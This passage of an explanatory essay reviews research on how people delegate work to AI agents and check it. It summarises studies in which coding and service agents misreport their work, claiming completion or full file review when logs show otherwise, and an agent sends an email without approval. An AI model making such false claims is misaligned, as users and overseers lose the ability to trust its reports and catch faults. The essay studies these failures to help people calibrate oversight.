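| Writing and sending an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students remarked that the agent had sent the email without asking, including one who acknowledged telling it to send the email once it was written. Pochampally and colleagues call this dissatisfaction "delegation regret", meaning that the agent does the task competently but the user wishes it had not acted without her permission. They attribute it to the email being irreversible and visible to someone else. The assignment check had higher stakes, but the agent only identified the right file, and the student could still look at it before submitting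 anything.

Students also rated the agent least successful on the email task, so they may have wanted a preview partly because they doubted its work. The student who had told the agent to send the email was worried about whether it would be right, explaining, "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." Under the model from the first section, even someone who cared only about results would want a preview here, since a mistake in a sent email matters more than the few seconds it takes to read a draft. To isolate the wish for control, researchers could test whether people still want to approve emails when they are certain that the drafts are perfect.

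In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This too could reflect a desire for control or ownership, or a belief that their changes would improve the forecasts. The clearest evidence of a motive other than expected accuracy still comes from the students in Dzindolet's experiment who wanted their reward to reflect their own performance, because they gave that reason themselves.

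### How closely belief follows accuracy

Asking whether delegation follows belief or accuracy may be misleading, since accuracy is one of the causes of belief. The results of Biswas and colleagues suggest that the AI's accuracy influenced later expectations by changing what people believed. Its accuracy in one task predicted people's starting beliefs in the next, but made no further difference once the researchers accounted for people's beliefs at the end of the first task. The practical questions are how much a difference in accuracy changes people's beliefs, and how much that change affects their decisions to delegate.

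A rough calculation suggests that people's beliefs reflect only a small part of the difference in accuracy between AIs. Suppose two people both start out believing that an AI is right 70% of the time, and hold that belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. One then sees ten answers from an AI that is right 30% of the time, and the other sees ten from an AI that is right 90% of the time. With full updating, they would end at 50% and 80%. If they updated half as much, they would end at 60% and 75%, so a 60-point gap in accuracy would produce only a 15-point gap in belief. By the odds in the first table, a 15-point increase in belief would raise delegation from, say, 50% of items to about 57%.

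More experience would help, but if people always adjusted their beliefs half as far as they should, the gap in belief could never exceed 30 points. Ten trials per task are too few to show whether people keep adjusting too little or their beliefs eventually match actual accuracy.

People's beliefs about an AI's reliability also depend on factors other than its accuracy. Before seeing any answers, participants rated the AI about eight points higher for each additional point they scored on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly also expected more of it. These differences matter most when people have little evidence about the task.

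These participants learned under favourable conditions. The AI's accuracy on each task stayed the same, and they found out immediately and without effort whether it had been right. Someone who uses an agent at work may discover a mistake weeks later or never, so she can overestimate the agent's accuracy for a long time. If she stops delegating, she gets no more evidence about the agent and may not notice when a newer version could do the work.

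## What agents say about their own work

At first, a developer who gives an agent an hour of programming usually has only the agent's report to judge the work by. The agent may have edited a dozen files and run fifty commands, and the report covers in a few paragraphs what it changed, what it tested and whether the task is finished. Reading all the changes could use up the time that delegating saved, so developers use the report to decide what to inspect and what to accept.

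Later agents also rely on these reports. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that an agent resuming a job in a new session works from the records of earlier sessions. If the user misses a false claim, it may therefore never be checked again.

### How often reports go beyond the evidence

Yang and colleagues studied logged sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public projects. They drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports about work the agent had done. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the log of the agent's actions up to that point, and another verified the results. They called a claim unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it asserted more than the log could support. The absence of a test did not by itself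 make a claim unfaithful.

By this standard, 162 of the reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. A wrong number in an otherwise accurate report counts as much as a false claim that the job is done, so the percentage does not measure how often the work itself failed.

To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers used a separate set of cases and classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. A claim can belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

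| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent wrote "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent counted 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for silent audio without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new release healthy on the strength of a check on the old one |

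In one case of overstated success, a user reported that a program could not find certain tables in its database. The agent added calls to a routine for creating them and wrote, "This ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only when challenged, and found that it discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment.

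The agent had changed the code, and agents had also done real work in many of the other cases where they made false claims. The agent that sent its changes to the wrong repository had first passed 225 tests. A user who saw those tests pass would have had good reason to believe the rest of the report.

Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further turns by the user and 12.71 minutes. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, so a few long cases pull up the averages. The minutes cover only the time the agent spent responding and running commands, so the time users spent reading, thinking and typing is unknown.

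Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably about the broken software rather than the false report.

The 69.3% may not hold for false claims in general, because Yang and colleagues began with claims that users had noticed and agents had admitted. A user who runs a broken program soon finds out that it doesn't work, but may never learn that the agent gave the wrong reason for a fault. An agent might also admit to an error it didn't make because a mistaken user objected. To guard against this, the researchers checked each claim against the log, and left 56 unclassified because there wasn't enough evidence in the log to settle them.

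The 37.24% figure doesn't have this problem, since it comes from the random sample. But the developers in that sample had chosen to publish their logs, and they were mostly early adopters. The sample also leaves out company projects, and it may leave out sessions that developers abandoned.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log. They tested it on 2,356 claims from the sampled reports. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful claims, while the simple question scored 80.42%.

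The published error rates imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught about 420 of these and wrongly flagged about 40 faithful claims, while the simple question caught about 290 and wrongly flagged about 80. These scores measure agreement with the researchers' labels, which may share some of the detector's errors.

### The false claims that users notice

The admitted cases came from a larger analysis. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. It found 16,118 such episodes. Two researchers checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine. In 22.58% of all the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work.

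In one case, a developer asked an agent to check item by item that a feature was complete. The agent replied that all ten tasks were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error about a missing database column.

The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared directly with the 37.24% of reports. It corresponds to about 3,600 episodes, which occurred in at most 18% of the sessions Tang and colleagues studied. Yang and colleagues found false claims in about twice that share of the reports they sampled, each from a different session. Some of the gap may arise because the two studies covered different mixes of sessions and Tang and colleagues dropped doubtful episodes, but a gap is also what one would expect if users miss many false claims or notice them without objecting.

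Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers made fewer and fewer objections per message, but a growing share of those objections were about misreporting. Other problems may have declined faster than misreporting, so the growing share does not mean that agents misreported more often. Part of the trend may come from the growing use of command-line agents, whose users complained of misreporting relatively often. When Tang and colleagues looked at command-line sessions and code-editor sessions separately, neither showed a statistically significant rise.

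### Claims of completeness in newer models

Researchers can catch false claims that users would miss if they give agents tasks that leave a record of what the agents did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running 12 recent models to review sets of files, for example to look for security flaws in a billing service. The models included Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, and Grok-4.6. Each model's working memory could hold all the files. The researchers counted a file as read if the model had received at least one line that appeared only in that file.

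The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything. It didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in the remaining 19.6%. More capable models within the Claude and GPT families were no more honest about incomplete reviews than weaker ones.

The files contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. A user who believed the false claim would have overestimated how thoroughly the agent had searched.

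The rates would probably be lower on everyday tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and complicated partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. They also tested the tasks mainly on Claude Opus while developing them, which may have made that model look worse.

They suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish. If a grader sees only the agent's summary, an agent that admits to skipping files may score lower than one that claims to have read them all. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, leaving no false reports to penalise. The study did not test either explanation. OpenAI did blame false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and reported reducing such claims by rewarding admissions of failure. When the later GPT-5.6 models left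 a review incomplete, they still hid or denied it 94% of the time.

The more often an agent reports success after failing, the less its reports of success should reassure a user. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often this happens in simulated customer-service tasks, where a database recorded whether an action, such as a refund, had gone through. The rate of false success claims among failed attempts ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

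Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p, always reports its successes, and also reports success on a share f of its failures. When it reports success, the probability that it has succeeded is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If p is 75%, a report of success raises the probability of success to 96% when f is 13%, but only to 79% when f is 79%. By the time the agent finishes, the programmer in the first section has already instructed it, so accepting its patch unread beats fixing the bug herself if the patch is more than (60 + 150)/250, or 84%, likely to be right. She should therefore accept the patch unread if the agent's f is 13% but not if it is 79%, although both agents succeed equally often.

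False claims were much rarer where the simulated customer could check the result. They made up 3% of failures in telecom support, where the customer could see whether the fault was gone, compared with 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail. Advani warns that one such setting is not enough to show that the customer's ability to check caused the difference.

### Asking for a probability of success

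A user could also ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates on 100 difficult programming tasks, using the models GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. One agent did the task, and a separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, the estimating agent could read the task and the existing code but not run anything. Afterwards it also saw the finished patch. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the patch before estimating.

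The table shows the average estimates and the share of success-failure pairs that the agent ranked correctly, which measures discrimination. Guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
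| Pairs ranked correctly before the work | 62% | 53% | 64% |
| Pairs ranked correctly after the work | 58% | 51% | 55% |
| Pairs ranked correctly after looking for bugs | 55% | 57% | 64% |

All three models were far too confident. Gemini was almost certain of success beforehand and predicted a 77% success rate after seeing the patches, but it succeeded only 22% of the time. A user could correct for an agent that always overestimates its chance of success by 40 points, but not for one whose estimates are nearly the same whether it succeeds or fails.

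All three models were slightly better at distinguishing successes from failures before the work than after it, even though by then they could see the finished patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. For example, one task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Beforehand, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the setting's exact internal name would be hard to find without outside documentation. Afterwards, it judged that the logic of the patch "seems sound" and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

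With only 100 tasks per model, none of these before-and-after differences is statistically significant. The pattern is suggestive because it appeared in all three models, but the improvement for Gemini was only two points.

Estimates made during the work were no more useful overall. Confidence fell as the work went on in 97% of the Claude runs and 71% of the GPT runs, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 17%, well below its actual success rate. The estimate was back up to 61% when the estimating agent saw only the finished patch.

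Telling the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration for all three models, because the agent then searched for reasons the patch might fail instead of reasons it might work. In one task, a patch that turned out to fail added a missing identifier to the list of fields that a book catalogue retrieves. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later step would still leave the field out of the results, and gave it 25%.

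However, calibration can improve even if the agent learns nothing new about the patch. These models failed on most of the tasks, so lowering all their estimates would have brought them closer to the truth. That seems to have happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures. A simple statistical correction to its original estimates worked better than the search for bugs. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. Those two may have found faults, but with so few tasks, the differences could also be due to chance.

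A user who accepted every patch with an estimate of at least 70% would have accepted 72% of the failed patches after an ordinary review and 45% after a search for bugs. The search cost 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for the review.

Newer models have replaced all three, and later studies still find overconfidence, though less of it in some models. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with freely available weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 points. Two small models that can run on a personal device overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, the small Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also found a small model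 more overconfident than larger ones, and found that giving agents more reasoning made almost no difference.

The advantage of estimating beforehand may not be general either. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment, and found that their judgements after the task were more accurate than their forecasts. An agent that can see whether a cup is on the table has better evidence of success than one that rereads its own patch. But the models were also more confident after the task, so they were still overconfident.

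### When an agent's doubt is informative

An agent's admission of failure can be worth taking seriously even if the agent rarely makes one. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared the final reports of coding agents that had built or improved other agents with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 such reports, the true rate of false admissions could still be as high as about 13%.

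Similarly, Smyth and colleagues found that agents admitting to an incomplete review missed 77% of the planted defects, more than any other group. Many of these admissions came from a task whose defects were especially hard to find, which explains part of the difference. The admissions were still useful, because users learned from them that somebody had to look at the remaining files.

Stated probabilities can also help users compare tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence consistently exceeded their success rate but still helped to rank tasks by likelihood of success. A user with time to check three results out of ten could start with the three in which the agent is least confident. How much this helps depends on the model and the task, and the rankings Kaddour and colleagues obtained were often little better than chance.

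An agent can also express doubt by stopping to ask a question. Anthropic reports that its coding agent does this more often on complex tasks. Questions are most useful when the agent lacks something that only the user can supply. Tang and colleagues describe a session in which a developer asked for pagination. The agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page. A question at the start would have settled what the developer wanted. Agents misread the developer's intent in 27% of the episodes in that study, and in 44% of those misreadings the instructions had left out something important.

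Asking first also gives users a chance to stop an action they don't want. The students who worked with Pochampally and colleagues wished they'd had that chance before the email went out. But asking doesn't prevent errors that the agent is unaware of. The agent that "fixed" the database didn't ask about the tables because it had already concluded that they would exist.

### How people read plans and explanations

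Users may see an agent's plan before any results, and a plan that looks good can also mislead them. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit-card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out. The researchers varied how much people could take part in each stage.

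Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and correct errors during execution, which improved the results. It did not make their trust match whether the outcome was correct. He and colleagues think plausible plans may have persuaded people to trust the agent when it was wrong, which the paper's abstract calls "mistrust". For example, a plan to book a flight can list sensible steps in the right order and still contain the wrong date. Taking part was also mentally demanding and made people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks they made the plan worse.

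The wording of an answer can also make an AI seem more reliable than it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the harder questions, so they had to judge largely by the explanation. The researchers compared participants' estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability the model assigned to its answer.

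People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the standard explanations. The models' internal confidence also predicted which answers were right better than people's judgments did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and they answered single questions instead of carrying out tasks. But a long, detailed work report may well raise users' confidence in the same way.

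Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People therefore respond to expressed doubt, and their overconfidence came partly from explanations that left it out.

Rewording agents' reports in this way would help only if the agents' confidence helped predict their success. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the probabilities that agents stated carried little information about whether they would succeed. A model's internal activity may be more informative. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) found that internal activity predicted the success of agents running small models better than the models' output did.

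## How people check an agent's work

A user who can't rely on an agent's report can inspect the work herself. If she finds every fault before it does harm, she loses little by overrating the agent. Such a check also lowers the delegation threshold, as explained in the first section, so she can badly overrate the agent and still be right to delegate.

This works only if she carries out the check even when she believes the agent has succeeded. Finding out whether a result is correct can take substantial time and effort, and someone who expects to find no faults has little reason to do it. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), which presents a tool for reviewing agents' plans, cites a study in which verification took up 22.4% of programmers' session time. That study concerned an assistant that suggests short pieces of code, whereas agents can change many files at once. *Position* (Wang,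 Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified were consistently longer than the reference solutions, which leaves the user more to read.

### Why a false belief can survive

Suppose the agent has just finished a patch for the programmer's online shop. As before, a correct patch is worth 100 to her, and she loses 150 if a fault goes undetected. If she finds the fault, she fixes the bug herself, which is worth 60, so finding it makes her 210 better off. A glance at the patch has no verification cost and reveals one fault in five, while a thorough review has a verification cost of 21 and reveals every fault.

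If she believes that a share e of the agent's patches are faulty, the review should pay when

0.8 × 210 × e > 21,

which means when e is above 12.5%. The agent's actual error rate is 25%. She believes it is 8%, and a colleague with the same payoffs believes it is 15%.

| | Programmer | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Believed error rate | 8% | 15% |
| Expected benefit of a thorough review | 13.4 | 25.2 |
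| Reviews thoroughly, at a cost of 21 | no | yes |
| Faults found in 100 patches | 5 | 25 |
| Apparent error rate | 5% | 25% |

Both make the best choice given what they believe. The colleague soon discovers that the agent is worse than he thought and keeps reviewing. The programmer finds even fewer faults than she expected, which seems to confirm that she was right not to look more closely. She loses 21 per patch on average, but she can't tell this from the faults she finds.

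If the review cost only 10, she would do it whenever she believed the error rate was above 6%. She would then review every patch despite her false belief, find the 25 faults and correct the belief. A cheap check therefore makes misjudgements less harmful and less likely to last.

The programmer's mistake persists because she counts a patch as correct whenever she sees no fault in it. If she knew that a glance reveals only a fifth of the faults, she could infer from finding five that there were probably about 25. She might also learn the truth if customers complained and she traced their complaints to the agent's patches.

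### Faults that pass the tests

Some people say they check an agent's work less after it succeeds. In one of 12 interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a regular AI user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked less when they were in a hurry or the stakes were low, which can be a sensible way to save effort.

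The same researchers then tested how well people find faults that nothing draws attention to. They had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed the provided tests on two, and passed those tests but broke a less obvious requirement on the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

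Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with a usable result. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five on 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the fault. They were only slightly more confident when they fixed it, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right.

Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether participants had fixed the hidden fault. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though part of that difference must be the time the repair took. They also tended to say that they had been more thorough on the tasks where they succeeded. People may therefore know roughly how thoroughly they checked, even if they don't know whether it was enough to find the fault.

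Programmers who rated themselves as more skilled in Python also fixed more of the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, as would be expected if using agents teaches people little about the faults they miss.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came right after one where the tests had failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. This fits the idea that a single success can make people less careful, but the 11 tasks came from only six people, and some faults were much harder to find than others.

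### How developers oversee agents

Developers do much of their checking before an agent has written anything. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used agents at work, 12 daily, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. The sample included 12 developers from Microsoft, the researchers' employer, partly because secrecy agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The interviews therefore show what some experienced users do, but not how common each practice is.

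The researchers distinguish four forms of oversight:

- *A priori control* means setting limits before giving the agent a task, for example by listing things it must never delete.
- *Co-planning* means working out with the agent how to do the task. Developers revised its plans, wrote difficult fragments themselves and divided the work into pieces they could test separately.
- *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary. Developers rarely did this, perhaps because their tasks were small enough for the agent to finish quickly.
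- *Post hoc review* means inspecting the result, which was the form they discussed most.

Some of this early work makes later checking easier. For example, a small function with a known input and output is easier to test than a change spread over a whole application. But reviewing was still laborious because the developers hadn't written the code. One spent quite some time working out how to adjust a font size. Whenever the developers asked for a correction, they felt they had to review the whole result again, since the agent might have altered something else.

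The developers checked the agent's work more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype meant only for a demonstration. This fits the calculation above, in which a review is worthwhile only at a higher error rate if an undetected fault would do less harm.

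### Four rules of thumb

The developers used rules of thumb to save time on review. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can examine everything an agent does. Each rule substitutes an easier question for whether the work is correct, so its usefulness depends on how well the answer to the easier question predicts correctness.

**Judging the work by the plan.** Several developers assumed that if the agent's plan was good, its work would be too. Reading the plan can catch a misunderstanding early, but it can't show whether the agent followed the plan. An analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, cited by Felder and colleagues, found that the agents often departed from the plans they were given. The plan may also be based on a false assumption. One of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed described a plan that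 couldn't work because of a network restriction documented only in another team's wiki.

Many people don't read plans closely either. Six of those ten practitioners skimmed them or limited the time they spent on them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. This can be reasonable if a proper check comes later. One practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the code line by line.

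**Treating passing tests as proof.** Tests are good evidence if they cover what the user needs and somebody has checked that they do. One developer thought he could ignore the code as long as people took full responsibility for the tests. But Wang and colleagues point out that developers rarely write tests before asking an AI for code, and that the tests are generated along with the code instead. An agent that misreads the requirement can then write the same mistake into both. Suppose a shop offers free shipping on orders over $100, but the agent sets the minimum at $50. It may write a test that expects free shipping on a $60 order, and the faulty code will pass. Even independent tests can miss a fault, as in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

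**Looking over the result.** Developers scanned lists of changed functions, the agent's summaries and diagrams of how data moved through the program. A quick look can reveal an unnecessary function or a missing file, but not a calculation that is wrong only for refunded orders. This check is even weaker when the developer looks only at the agent's own account. One developer was satisfied when the agent "did the right thing based on what it said", but work that matches the agent's account can still be wrong, and agents' reports often contain false claims.

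**Trust in unfamiliar areas.** Some developers trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but said he was "not a judge of Go".

It can be right to delegate more in such cases. A newcomer to Go would do worse work herself than an expert would, which lowers her delegation threshold. But her ignorance of Go isn't evidence that the agent writes it well, and the beginners' results in the Python experiment suggest that it makes her less likely to notice the agent's mistakes. She therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on her own knowledge, such as a colleague's review.

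Another developer, working in an unfamiliar area, gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if their answers were similar. This check is less useful if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each is right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a change is safe to release. If their errors are independent, both are right in 56.25% of cases and both are wrong in 6.25%, so when they agree, they are right 90% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they always agree, and their shared answer is still right only 75% of the time.

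Two agents probably share some of their errors but not all. Agents from different companies may have learned from much the same public code, and if they get the same prompt, both may go wrong when it leaves out an important requirement. If each agent is right in 75% of cases, with both right in 65% and both wrong in 15%, their agreement raises the chance that the answer is right from 75% to 81%. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because it means that at least one of them is wrong.

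### How scientists check AI-written code

Scientists often write programs without knowing what the right output should be, for example when they simulate something nobody can observe or search new data for a pattern. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts from a 2025 survey in which researchers each described one task they had done with AI and how they decided the result was acceptable. Nearly all worked in the United States, and the typical respondent had six years' programming experience.

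| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a graph or other image | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain the code | 2.8% |
| Used a set of automated tests | 2.8% |
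| Asked a colleague or other expert | 2.0% |
| Asked another AI | 0.4% |

A program can run without an error and still give the wrong number, so running the code is not always a sufficient check. It may be enough for debugging if the only aim is to get rid of an error message. Running the code was the only check in 31 of the 88 debugging accounts, but in only 7 of the 59 accounts of mathematical or scientific computing, where researchers also compared results with published ones or worked out a few values by hand.

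Some informative checks took little effort. One researcher made two small data files for which the answer was obvious and ran the code on those first. Others judged graphs by looking at them, and one called the result "literally visually validated". Looking is enough to check the colour of a line, but a tidy graph can still show the wrong data.

The figures probably understate how much people checked. O'Brien and colleagues counted only what respondents explicitly mentioned, so someone who described looking at a graph did not count as having run the code that produced it. Most respondents mainly used ChatGPT rather than an agent, and they usually handled the code themselves. A person who delegates to an agent may never see the code.

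Researchers who reported using more kinds of checks were no more confident in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. Their confidence was more closely related to how much they trusted the AI to do the task (r = 0.33) and how well they thought they could do it alone (r = 0.30). People may think their checks are good enough partly because they already expect the code to be right, which would make them less likely to notice when that expectation is wrong. But task difficulty could also explain the correlation, since people have good reason to be confident in both the AI and their own judgement when a task is easy.

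### Whether reviewers become less careful

On many software projects, someone other than the developer reviews a change before it becomes part of the program. This review could protect the project from a developer who trusts an agent too much, unless reviewers also begin to expect few errors.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how reviewing changed over time among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on GitHub. From the earlier half of each person's reviews to the later half, the share that approved the pull request rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that requested corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

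The researchers think the best explanation is habituation, in which reviewers grew used to agents' work and checked it less closely. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code would have approved more of it but inspected it just as thoroughly. They also found that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to reduce their comments the most.

However, the number of comments depends on the problems reviewers find as well as the effort they make. If agents' code improved, equally careful reviewers would approve more of it and have less to comment on. More approvals and fewer comments would also tend to occur together because a reviewer who approves a change has less reason to explain what is wrong with it. The four main agents in the study all received updates in 2025, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly.

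They tried to rule out other explanations. The size of the pull requests hardly changed, and approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the date. In the same projects, the approval rate for people's pull requests fell from 37.8% to 29.1% between January and June 2025, while the rate for agents' pull requests rose. Reviewers therefore don't seem to have become more lenient towards everyone. But this comparison covers only approvals, so it can't show whether comments on people's code were declining too.

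In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they adopted agents. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But so did the reviews of 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, so agents may not have caused the change.

The control group changes the reading because a comparison of the same people before and after shows everything that changed in the meantime. Suppose that comments per review fall from 1.0 to 0.8 among developers who adopt agents. Without a control group, one might blame agents for the whole drop. If comments fall by the same amount among developers whose projects have no agents, the estimated effect of agents is

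(0.8 − 1.0) − (0.8 − 1.0) = 0.

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend if neither had adopted agents. It could miss a real effect if developers in the control group were using AI in ways that left no trace in their repositories, because AI might then have made both groups less careful.

The two studies also measured different things. Yu, Jia and colleagues followed reviewers as they gained experience with agents' pull requests, and Awan compared developers before and after they adopted agents. People may therefore become more lenient towards agents in particular, even though adopting agents doesn't change how they review overall. But the main evidence for habituation was the decline in comments, and a similar decline in projects without agents makes that evidence much weaker.

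Neither study shows whether more faults got through review. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), software that scans code for likely problems gave about 18% more warnings for projects that adopted agents than for similar projects. This suggests that reviewers still had many problems to find, but it doesn't show whether agents' code got better or worse while approvals rose.

Awan also found that developers who adopted agents tested somewhat more on all three measures, and that their pull request descriptions were 77% longer. This counts against the idea that they had simply become careless, but agents can write both tests and descriptions. Haque, Ingale and Csallner found in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* that the share of agents' pull requests containing tests rose from 31% to 52% over time, but they did not assess the tests' quality. More tests may therefore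 mean that developers check more, or only that agents produce more of what developers look for.

Reviewers of code also see only part of what an agent does. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program, so many agents ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. It says the requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to them. Most of the requests may be harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people approve them carelessly.

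A survey of 203 developers gives more direct evidence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. Knowing the risks may not make people more careful, or those who use agents most freely may come across more problems.

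## Whether failures limit the autonomy people grant

Developers who approve an agent's actions without a close look give it more autonomy than its permission system is supposed to allow. One might still expect the agent's own failures to keep this in check. The argument is simple:

1. Agents fail often.
2. People notice the failures.
3. People grant autonomy in proportion to the reliability they observe.
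4. Agents' failures therefore limit the autonomy people grant.

If this is right, an unreliable agent can do only limited damage, because people will take work away from it or watch it closely.

Autonomy here means how much an agent does without its user's involvement. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish five user roles, in order of increasing agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A programmer who has to confirm every command is an approver, and she becomes an observer if she lets the agent run and only watches.

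### How often agents fail

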